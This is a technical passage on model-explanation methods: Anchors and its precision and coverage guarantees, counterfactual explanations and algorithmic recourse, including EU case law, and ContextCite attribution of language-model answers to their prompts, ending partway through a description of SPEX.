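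The same three researchers had created LIME, and they designed Anchors to address a weakness they saw in it. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in that sentence. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would misjudge the word's effect on the model's prediction, and a list of weights doesn't show where the weights apply. A rule applies only where its conditions hold, so the reader can tell when to stop relying on it.

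### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a set of conditions that the explained input x meets, such as "the text contains 'bad'" or "age is between 28 and 37". To test a rule, the analyst keeps the components it names and alters the rest at random. Let x′ be an altered input. The precision of the rule is the probability that the prediction survives when the rule holds:

prec(A) = P( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ meets A )

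Its coverage is the probability that an altered input meets the rule when the analyst holds nothing fixed:

cov(A) = P( x′ meets A )

A rule that names every component has a precision of 1, but it applies to little besides x itself. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, usually 0.95. Queries can only estimate precision, so the formal requirement is

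P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. The two probabilities concern different things. An anchor may fail on up to 5% of the altered inputs that meet it. There is also up to a 5% chance that the search drew misleading samples and returned a rule that fails more often than that.

Anchors checks only whether the label changed, so it works on models that return no scores. To apply it to the sickness example, call a patient "ill" if the score is above 0, and let each symptom be present in half of the altered patients. These are the possible rules for the patient with both symptoms:

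| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 3/4 | 1 |
| Fever present | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cough present | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fever and cough present | 1 | 1/4 |

The empty rule fails only for patients with neither symptom. Either symptom is enough by itself, so there are two equally good anchors, and the method returns one of them. A user who reads "fever present, therefore ill" could easily conclude that the cough doesn't matter. The label also doesn't show that a second symptom lowers the score from 5 to 2.

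As with the other methods, the explanation depends on how the analyst alters the input. If each symptom were present in 80% of the altered patients, the empty rule would have a precision of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. It would pass the threshold, and the explanation would be that the model classifies almost everyone as ill.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

With d components there are 2^d possible rules, too many to test. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an early version of the method that builds a single rule greedily. It starts with the empty rule, tries adding each available condition, keeps the most precise result and repeats until the precision is high enough. This tends to produce a short rule, and short rules tend to have high coverage.

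Each round has to find the most precise of many candidate rules, and using the same number of queries on each would be wasteful. The 2018 version treats this as a bandit problem, which is like finding the slot machine with the highest average payout in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play is one query on an altered input that meets the rule. A play returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so a machine's average payout is the rule's precision.

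Anchors allots its queries with KL-LUCB, a method from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for every candidate. If n queries on a candidate have kept the prediction a fraction p̂ of the time, the interval contains every precision q for which

n · [ p̂ log(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true precision of q would fit an observed fraction of p̂. A larger β gives wider intervals and more confidence. Each step then goes as follows:

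1. Find the leader, the candidate with the highest observed precision.
2. Find its closest rival, the other candidate whose interval reaches highest.
3. Make one query for each and update both intervals.
4. Stop once the top of the rival's interval is no more than ε above the bottom of the leader's. Otherwise return to step 1.

A few queries are enough to rule out a poor candidate. Kaufmann's 2015 slides, *The information complexity of sequential resource allocation*, give an example with six slot machines in which the method played two machines 771 and 459 times and another only 23 times.

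These intervals suit Anchors because they are narrow when the observed fraction is near 1, as it is for good rules. The algorithm raises β slowly as it runs, but suppose β is fixed at 3, which corresponds to about 95% confidence in the lower limit. If every query keeps the prediction, the lower limit reaches 0.95 after 59 queries. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, whose width doesn't depend on the observed fraction, and would need 600 queries to reach the same limit.

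A greedy search can't undo a bad early choice, so the 2018 version uses beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round instead of one. If a leading candidate's interval contains τ, the method keeps querying the model until the interval lies entirely above or below τ. It discards any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions cannot raise coverage. It then returns the anchor with the highest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

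Some predictions have no short anchor. In one example from income data, a model predicted a 57% chance that a man earned more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, occupation and age band. This long rule shows little more than that he is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

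### Reusing rules to save queries

Anchors becomes slow when each query is slow. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 513 seconds per explanation when the black box was Llama 3 8B, a language model, classifying the sentiment of short reviews. To reduce this time, the paper proposes storing half-finished rules and reusing them on similar inputs, a method first published in 2025.

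Suppose MAnchors has already explained "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" and stored the rule "contains 'best'". The next input is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". If the two inputs are similar enough, MAnchors replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new text, which here might be "nice". It then continues the usual search from that rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. It stores rules with a precision of about 0.8 because these more general rules transfer better than those that have reached 0.95.

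| Task and model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
| Reviews, random forest | 32.1 s | 18.9 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 513 s | 58.7 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Photographs, YOLOv8 | 61.3 s | 31.9 s | 1.92× | 47% |

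The speedup is largest where it is most useful, although even a minute per explanation is slow. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, which seems a reasonable trade-off. The method saves time only over many explanations, since the first input has nothing to reuse. An input's explanation can also now depend on which inputs came before it. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 for both methods, which by their own definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold.

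### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to altered inputs, so its meaning depends on how the software alters them. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues use marginal replacement, as Kernel SHAP does, so a row with "married" held fixed may get its other values from an unmarried teenager. For images, they keep the rule's superpixels and lay a different photograph over the others. A classifier still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for some of the resulting pictures, including a beagle's face on a human body. These results are informative about the classifier, but they give little evidence of how often the rule would hold for ordinary photographs.

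The guarantee can still hold for real inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of three datasets (income, re-arrest after prison and loan defaults), then checked the anchors against the models' predictions for real test rows. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was below 95% in only two of the nine cases. Applying LIME's weights to every test row gave an average precision of 66% to 81%.

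Anchors can also fail badly. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) used anchors with a precision threshold of 0.95 to explain a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. They then used a probability model fitted to the training images to fill in the pixels outside each anchor realistically. The anchors kept the prediction only 66% of the time on average, when guessing between the two digits would be right about half the time. On income data the figure was 98%. The difference probably arises because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other, which makes the rest of the image hard to simulate.

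The effect of the alterations on the rule is clearest in text. The 2018 paper replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. But *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) explains that the public software, by default, replaces each word outside the rule with probability ½, using a meaningless placeholder. The software also looks for the shortest precise rule, because measuring coverage requires a collection of texts that the user may not have.

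A model might call a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly includes both words. If the review contains "very" m times and the rule includes only "good", the prediction changes only when the software replaces every "very", which has probability 1/2^m. With four occurrences, the rule's precision is 1 − 1/16 = 0.94, so it needs "very" as well. With five, the precision is 1 − 1/32 = 0.97, and "good" is enough on its own. Lopardo and colleagues ran the software 100 times on each version of the review and found that "very" usually disappeared from the anchor at the fifth occurrence.

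The guarantee holds in this example, but the rule "contains 'good', therefore positive" is wrong for every review that contains "good" without "very". All of an anchor's exceptions can be of the same kind, and if that kind is common in real use, the rule will fail far more than 5% of the time.

In a more encouraging part of the same analysis, Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for linear text classifiers and under some simplifying assumptions, an exhaustive version of the search selects only words that favour the prediction, starting with the most influential. (A word's influence here is its coefficient times a weight for how rare it is.) In practice the software follows this order closely only when the model is less confident. On Yelp reviews, the overlap between the anchor and the most influential words, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 when the model's confidence was below 75% but 0.35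 over all reviews. Ties like the one between fever and cough are common because, when the model is confident, many short rules pass the threshold and the software picks among them more or less at random.

### Rules with a proof

The minimal sufficient sets in Marques-Silva and Huang's argument against Shapley values are also called sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason amounts to an anchor with a precision of 1 and no exceptions on any input. In the sickness example, "fever present" and "cough present" are both sufficient reasons.

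An analyst could prove sufficiency for a handful of yes-or-no components by querying the model on every combination. With more components, the proof has to use the model's structure, such as the branches of a decision tree or a logical formula equivalent to the classifier, and it becomes slow as their number grows.

The proof also makes the explanation longer. On income data with 11 columns, Wang and colleagues found that sufficient reasons used 4.3 columns on average, while anchors used 2.0 and kept the prediction 98% of the time. Most users would do better with the shorter rule. A proof is worth the extra length when a single exception would be serious, such as in a safety check.

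Wang and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method chooses the components that make the classifier most confident on average when a model of the data fills in the rest. On handwritten digits, their explanations held 86% of the time when they used as many pixels as the anchors did, and 99% of the time with ten pixels. The test favored their method, because both used the same data model. The method also needs a classifier whose average prediction it can calculate efficiently, which rules out most black boxes.

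### The user study of 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used tables, one about income and one about re-arrest. Participants looked at ten of the model's predictions, then predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Each participant saw LIME explanations for one table and anchors for the other.

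The remaining tasks used a model that answers questions about a picture. For each of two pictures, participants predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after. The explanation again came from LIME for one picture and from anchors for the other. In all tasks, the researchers told participants to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

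Each cell below gives precision (the percentage of answers that were right), coverage (the percentage of cases that participants answered) and the average seconds per prediction:

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 / 29.8 | 83.1 / 63.5 / 35.7 | 61.5 / 39.8 / 18.7 | 68.4 / 30.8 / 13.9 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 / 28.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 57.5 / 71.5 / 8.6 | 76.3 / 54.2 / 11.1 |
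| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 / 13.0 | 97.8 / 24.6 / 14.4 | 93.0 / 31.9 / 5.4 | 98.9 / 27.3 / 3.7 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 / 37.8 | 72.9 / 63.1 / 24.4 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 / 10.5 | 95.8 / 45.4 / 19.2 | – | – |

With anchors, participants were right at least 93% of the time in every condition except income with two anchors, and they were always faster than with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors would make them more precise. The other two mistakenly expected to be more precise with LIME.

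However, participants with anchors answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all cases that people predicted correctly, and on this measure LIME did better in all six comparisons. For re-arrest with one explanation, the share was 54% with LIME, 24% with anchors, and 53% with no explanation. Anchors did reduce confident mistakes. For the first picture, participants gave wrong answers in about 30% of cases with LIME and 2% with anchors.

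The study therefore supports anchors for people who can say "I don't know" and for whom a wrong belief about the model would be harmful. Someone who has to guess every time might be better off with LIME. The instruction to answer only when very confident also favoured anchors, because it is clear when they apply. And since the round without explanations always came first, practice may account for some of the time saved in the rounds with explanations.

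## Counterfactual search: a small change that alters the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, whereas Anchors describes what keeps the prediction the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the standard example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before trying again.

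### The objective

Let x be the original input, x′ a candidate counterfactual and y′ the output the person wants. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, and the second is the distance from the original input. The search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. They suggest the distance

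d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of age on a comparable scale. Taking absolute differences instead of squares favours answers that alter few features. With squares, a change of 2 in one feature costs 4, while a change of 1 in each of two features costs only 2, so the search spreads its changes around. With absolute differences, both cost 2.

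The choice of distance made a large difference in the researchers' test on law students. A neural network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, and the researchers searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contain only 0 and 1. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the weighted absolute distance, earlier grades stayed fixed and the results became readable. For one Black student, the search changed the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and race from Black to white.

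A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the network used race. The network may have used race even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only one of many ways to change the prediction.

### Searching with queries alone

Wachter and colleagues' *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* runs the search with Adam, an optimiser that follows gradients, so whoever runs the search needs access to the model's gradients, and only the person who receives the explanation can do without it. Other methods need only to query the model. The simplest is probably the random version of DiCE, a software package described in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). It replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from the training data, then tries two features,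 then three, and stops at the first change that flips the prediction.

Growing Spheres doesn't even need data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it for a user who has only the input and the model's label for any point they submit. It looks for a point e with a different label and a low cost, ‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀, which is the straight-line distance plus a charge of γ for every feature changed. Minimising this directly is difficult, so the method deals with distance first and the number of changes second:

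1. Scale all features to the same range. Draw 10,000 random points in a small ball of radius η around x and query the model on each.
2. If any point gets a different label, halve η and start again, so that the search doesn't step over a nearby boundary.
3. Once the ball contains no such point, sample the shell between η and 2η, then the shell between 2η and 3η, and so on outwards until a label changes. Keep the nearest point with a different label.
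4. Take the feature that changed least and restore its original value. If the label is still different, do the same with the next smallest change. Stop when a restoration brings the old label back, and undo that restoration.

Suppose step 3 finds an accepted loan applicant whose income differs from the original applicant's by 0.50, debt by 0.20 and age by 0.03. Restoring the original age doesn't change the prediction, but restoring the original debt brings back the refusal. The method therefore reports the changes in income and debt. It never checks whether the change in debt would have been enough alone, so its answers can include unnecessary changes.

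Laugel and colleagues tested counterfactual search on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be widely shared. The model predicted that "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would be unpopular. That prediction would have changed if the least popular article it referred to had received 2,016 more shares and the top articles for its keywords had averaged 913 more. For 80% of articles, the search changed nine features or fewer.

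On pictures of handwritten 8s and 9s, the method changed at most 62 of 784 pixels. But one altered 9 still looked like a smudged 9, even though the classifier now called it an 8. Laugel and colleagues accept such results because they want to learn about the classifier, including where it is wrong. This is reasonable for debugging, but unrealistic inputs are not useful as advice.

LORE, which *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced, returns rules instead of a single altered input. It generates samples with a genetic algorithm, starting from copies of x. In each of ten generations it keeps the fittest candidates, swaps some feature values between pairs of them and replaces other values at random. A candidate's fitness is

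[1 if it has the wanted label] + [1 − its distance from x] − [1 if it is identical to x]

LORE runs this once for each label, which yields about 1,000 samples concentrated near the decision boundary. It then trains a decision tree on these samples, as labeled by the black box. The path that x follows through the tree explains the decision, and paths to the opposite decision give the counterfactuals. For example, suppose the tree denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and four paths lead to approval. Two require one change each, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job, and the other two require two changes. LORE reports the two that require only one change.

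These rules describe the tree, which may not match the black box. When the researchers built altered inputs from LORE's counterfactual rules, the black box agreed with the tree on only 59% of them, so about four in ten suggested changes would have failed. Checking each suggestion with one query to the black box before showing it to anyone would catch these failures.

### The sickness score

Suppose a clinic treats anyone whose sickness score is at least 3. The patient with both symptoms scores 2 and goes untreated. Removing either symptom would raise the score to 5, so the patient has two equally short counterfactuals, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

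Both counterfactuals are true but make poor advice. The patient can't stop having a fever at will, and would need treatment less if they could. Cough medicine might hide the cough and get the patient treated, but it wouldn't change the illness. A patient who followed both suggestions would score 0 and go untreated again.

The clinic, however, should want to see either sentence, because each exposes a rule that turns people away for having an extra symptom. Kernel SHAP's attributions of +1 and +1 did not reveal this rule.

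### Making the answer usable

Researchers have added several requirements to make counterfactuals more useful as advice, a use they call algorithmic recourse. The first is that a counterfactual should change few features. Growing Spheres restores some features to their original values, LORE picks the rules with the fewest conditions that x fails, and DiCE's random search tries changing single features first.

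The suggested values should also be plausible. A search that treats symptoms as numbers might suggest a cough value of 2/3, even though a patient either has a cough or doesn't. (If the model follows 5 · fever + 5 · cough − 8 · fever · cough for values between 0 and 1, this cough value gives a score of exactly 3 when fever is 1.) Wachter and colleagues kept values within the range of the training data, ran the search separately for each race category, and kept the result closest to the original case. Some later methods move only towards real cases that got the wanted outcome, while others search inside a generative model trained on real cases. Both approaches need data as well as queries to the model.

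Advice should involve only things a person can change. A random search can hold the other features fixed, or let age rise but not fall. Laugel and colleagues left such restrictions to future work. However, a search that holds gender fixed can't reveal that gender decided the case, so someone who wants to contest a decision needs the unrestricted search.

People's circumstances differ, so several diverse counterfactuals are more helpful than one. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random points and keep the distinct endpoints. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a data point is an outlier, divides the space into regions and accepts a new counterfactual only from a region it hasn't used yet.

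These requirements conflict. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods, using up to 50 rejected cases per test. The table shows five methods on a neural network that predicts credit defaults from 20 features. The last column is the average distance to the five most similar real cases, so a lower number means a more plausible answer.

| Method | Success rate | Features changed | Distance from applicant | Distance from real cases |
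|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres (queries only) | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 |
| EMC-COLS (queries only) | 100% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Wachter and colleagues (gradients) | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| FACE (moves towards real cases) | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| CFVAE (generative model) | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

Growing Spheres always found a counterfactual, but its counterfactuals were far from both the applicant and real cases. EMC-COLS also only queries the model, and it did better on all three measures of quality, so the restriction to queries doesn't explain Growing Spheres' weaker results. However, EMC-COLS took about 20 times as long. The gradient method's counterfactuals were closest to the applicant, but its averages exclude the 30% of cases where it failed, which were probably the harder ones.

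A short distance is also only a rough guide to which counterfactual people prefer. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the closest counterfactual matched the preferred one in 63.81% of cases. A model tailored to each user, based on a second study with 41 participants, predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy. It is also uncertain whether counterfactuals help people understand a model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared them with feature-importance scores and with no explanation, and didn't confirm the benefits for understanding and trust that earlier work had reported.

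### Many answers, and who picks one

The tie between fever and cough is typical. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), even very similar methods can give clearly different counterfactuals, and there is no agreed way to rank counterfactuals that flip the prediction.

Counterfactual explanations are open to abuse because the explainer can choose which change to report. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but doesn't mention that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

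They then tested whether an auditor could catch this. A provider ran DiCE's random search ten times per person on income data and claimed to report the answer with the fewest changes, but avoided any answer that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code and all ten answers found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases and could have caught the provider in 8 of the first 100. Detection was easier when the provider claimed to minimise distance, because answers rarely tie on distance. Random variation also makes a dishonest provider harder to detect. When Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds, the search that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted search in 25 of 100 comparisons.

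They recommend fixing and publishing the procedure in advance instead of relying on detection afterwards. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that affected people query the model several times themselves. The woman in the example could then ask what would happen if only her gender changed. This is the better reply to the objection because it takes the choice away from the party with a reason to hide something. But enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, and people may not know which questions to ask.

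### Changing an input and changing the world

A counterfactual holds every other input constant, but in reality the others often change too. An applicant who follows advice to get a master's degree will be older and perhaps in debt by the time they finish, and the model may reject the new combination of inputs.

Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also helps people check their records for errors. If a bank has recorded someone's income wrongly, correcting it doesn't change the other entries, so the counterfactual gives exactly the right answer. They add that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. These arguments are a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a weak defence of using them as advice.

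König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, separate three things an adviser could look for:

- an ordinary counterfactual, the cheapest altered input that the model accepts
- causal recourse, the cheapest action that will probably lead the model to accept the person, once its side effects on other features have played out
- improvement-focused recourse, the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified.

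In one example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs. A master's degree makes someone a better programmer, whereas frequent activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, is only a sign of being one. An applicant can fake that activity with a tool that posts updates every day. An ordinary counterfactual or causal recourse might recommend this, but improvement-focused recourse would not.

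### When the model changes

Advice may stop working when a company retrains its model. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to withstand such changes. They generated advice using a neural network trained on German credit data, then tested it on a second network trained on a shifted version of the data. The share of advice that still worked ranged from 34% to 100% across the methods. LARR, the method that scored 100%, found no valid advice at all for a neural network on data about criminal defendants.

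Advice can also stop working because people follow it. If many applicants fake their GitHub activity, it stops predicting skill, and the next model won't rely on it. König and colleagues simulated this effect with a model that predicts college grades. After they retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse, but didn't fall with improvement-focused recourse.

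This experiment was close to a worst case, because the researchers had made it easier to change a sign of ability than to change ability itself. The result still supports their recommendation to advise only actions that improve a person's real qualifications. But following that recommendation requires knowing which features are causes and which are signs, and no amount of querying the model can reveal this.

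### The right to an explanation in EU law

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because they believed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the GDPR does contain such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. But the score Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed to her suggested very good credit. The firm told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". A court in Vienna asked what the GDPR required the firm to tell her.

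The judges held that people subject to such automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must explain the system even if it is complex.

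Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This clearly favours counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The paragraph also doesn't mention a closest change or specify how many variations a firm should report. A single counterfactual includes only the features it changes, so it might not be enough to show the customer which of her data the firm used.

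According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which is a reason not to rely only on a search that leaves out features they can't change. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

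## ContextCite: a language model's answer traced to its prompt

The methods so far explain a label or a score. A language model returns text, so an analyst who wants to know which part of a prompt produced an answer must first decide what to measure. Suppose someone gives a chatbot ten news articles and asks who won an election. The analyst has no fixed list of classes whose scores can be compared. The answer also varies between attempts, because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it computes. If the answer changes after the analyst deletes a paragraph, the change may be due to the deletion or to chance.

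Prompts can contain thousands of tokens, and services usually charge per token, so a method that needs thousands of queries can get expensive. Some services also return only the text, without token probabilities.

An analyst can turn generated text into a number in two main ways. The first, which ContextCite uses, is to hold the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains after each alteration. This avoids the randomness because the model generates nothing new. The second is to generate new answers and compare their meaning with the original's.

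### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's sparse linear surrogate to answers based on supplied documents, which they call the context. Their method takes these steps:

1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each sentence with probability ½, and delete the others.
3. Compute the probability that the model would give the original answer, word for word, to the same question.
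4. Convert that probability to log-odds. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso. Its weights are the attributions.

A language model gives the probability of each token given everything before it, so the probability of a whole answer r₁, r₂, …, r_m is a product:

fₓ(z) = Π p( rⱼ | remaining context, question, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁ )

Writing g(z) for the log-odds, log[ fₓ(z) / (1 − fₓ(z)) ], ContextCite looks for the weights that minimise

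Σ ( g(z) − b − w₁z₁ − … − w_d z_d )² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The log-odds are useful because the probability of a long answer is tiny. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no kernel, so every mask counts equally.

To explain one statement in a longer answer, the analyst multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens and keeps the earlier part of the answer in place. The analyst can therefore reuse the same queries to explain every statement.

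In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many queries as sentences, but the Lasso can work with fewer if most weights are zero. The number it needs grows roughly as k log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and found that k is usually small even in long contexts. Still, an explanation from 32 queries takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer.

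### Three situations with the same attributions

Suppose an assistant reads a company's notes, is asked who is on call this weekend, and answers "Priya". Only two sentences in the notes, A and B, affect this answer. They might be separate hints. They might be useful only together, as with "The head of payments is on call" and "Priya is the head of payments". Or each might be enough alone, as with "Priya is on call" and "The weekend rota lists Priya". The table gives invented probabilities of the answer "Priya" in each case.

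| Sentences kept | Separate hints | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In log-odds, 0.95 is 2.94, 0.50 is 0 and 0.05 is −2.94. If the four masks are equally common and the penalty is negligible, A's weight is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it:

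- Separate hints: 1.47 − (−1.47) = 2.94
- Both needed: 0 − (−2.94) = 2.94
- Either enough: 2.94 − 0 = 2.94

ContextCite gives sentences A and B the same weight, 2.94, in all three situations, so a reader can't tell from the weights whether the model would still give the answer if one sentence were removed. The surrogate fits exactly only when the sentences are separate hints. When the answer requires both sentences, the surrogate predicts a probability of 0.19 with only one of them, but the true probability is 0.05.

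Each sentence's attribution shrinks as the answer depends on more sentences together. If an answer needs five sentences, each one matters only when the mask keeps the other four, which happens one time in 16, and its weight falls to 0.37. There is also a 36% chance that none of 32 random masks keeps all five. The answer is then improbable under every mask, and the surrogate cannot identify the five sentences. A similar problem arises when five sentences repeat the same fact, because the answer changes only when the mask removes all five.

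Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect repeated information to cause failures. They suggest checking the surrogate's predictions on a few held-out masks. This takes little compute and is worth doing, but the held-out masks can miss the same rare combinations as the original sample.

Fitting ContextCite's regression directly to the sickness score, without log-odds or a penalty, gives each symptom a weight of +1. Like Kernel SHAP, the regression then does not show the interaction.

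### How well it predicts deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One dataset has news articles to summarise, and another has questions that require facts from several documents. The third, TyDi QA, has questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872.

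ContextCite evaluates attributions with two measures. The first is how far the log-probability of the statement falls when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences are deleted. The second is how accurately the summed attributions rank the probabilities that result from deleting random sets of sentences.

With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including attention weights, gradients and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the statement. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Deleting one sentence at a time is by definition the best way to find the single most influential sentence, but it requires one query per sentence in the article.

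Both measures delete sentences exactly as ContextCite does, so they favour it, just as the deletion test favours RISE. They are good evidence that the attributions predict the effect of deletions, but they do not test whether deletion is a good way to study a prompt.

ContextCite also found more influential sentences than a version that used Kernel SHAP's sample weights, especially with few queries. Its attributions predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately when the components were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because an answer can depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

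### Finding words that work together

"Her acting never fails to impress" is a compliment, but removing "never" makes it a criticism. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence to show a limitation of methods that give each word a single number. These methods give both "never" and "fails" a positive attribution, which doesn't show that "fails" is positive only next to "never".

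An analyst could add a term to the surrogate for every group of words, as PolySHAP does, but 100 words have more than 75 million groups of five. SPEX finds the important groups without listing them all. It writes the model's output as a sum of the same terms that OddSHAP uses, one for each group of components T,

fₓ(z) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of members of T that z keeps)

This is a Fourier representation, and the coefficient F(T) measures how much the group T matters. For the sickness score, where each symptom is 1 if present and 0 if absent, it is

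3 − 0.5 · (−1)^fever − 0.5 · (−1)^cough − 2 · (−1)^(fever + cough)

The pair's coefficient is four times as large as either symptom's, so the interaction that Kernel SHAP hid is now the most prominent part of the explanation.

SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. It searches for them as follows:

1. Query the model on a structured set of masks, chosen so that the 2^d unknown coefficients collapse into a few hundred sums. Most sums then contain at most one large coefficient.
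2. Repeat the queries with some components flipped, so that kept ones are removed and removed ones are kept. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped components.
3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which group the coefficient belongs to.
4. Subtract that coefficient from every sum it appears in, which may isolate others, and continue.

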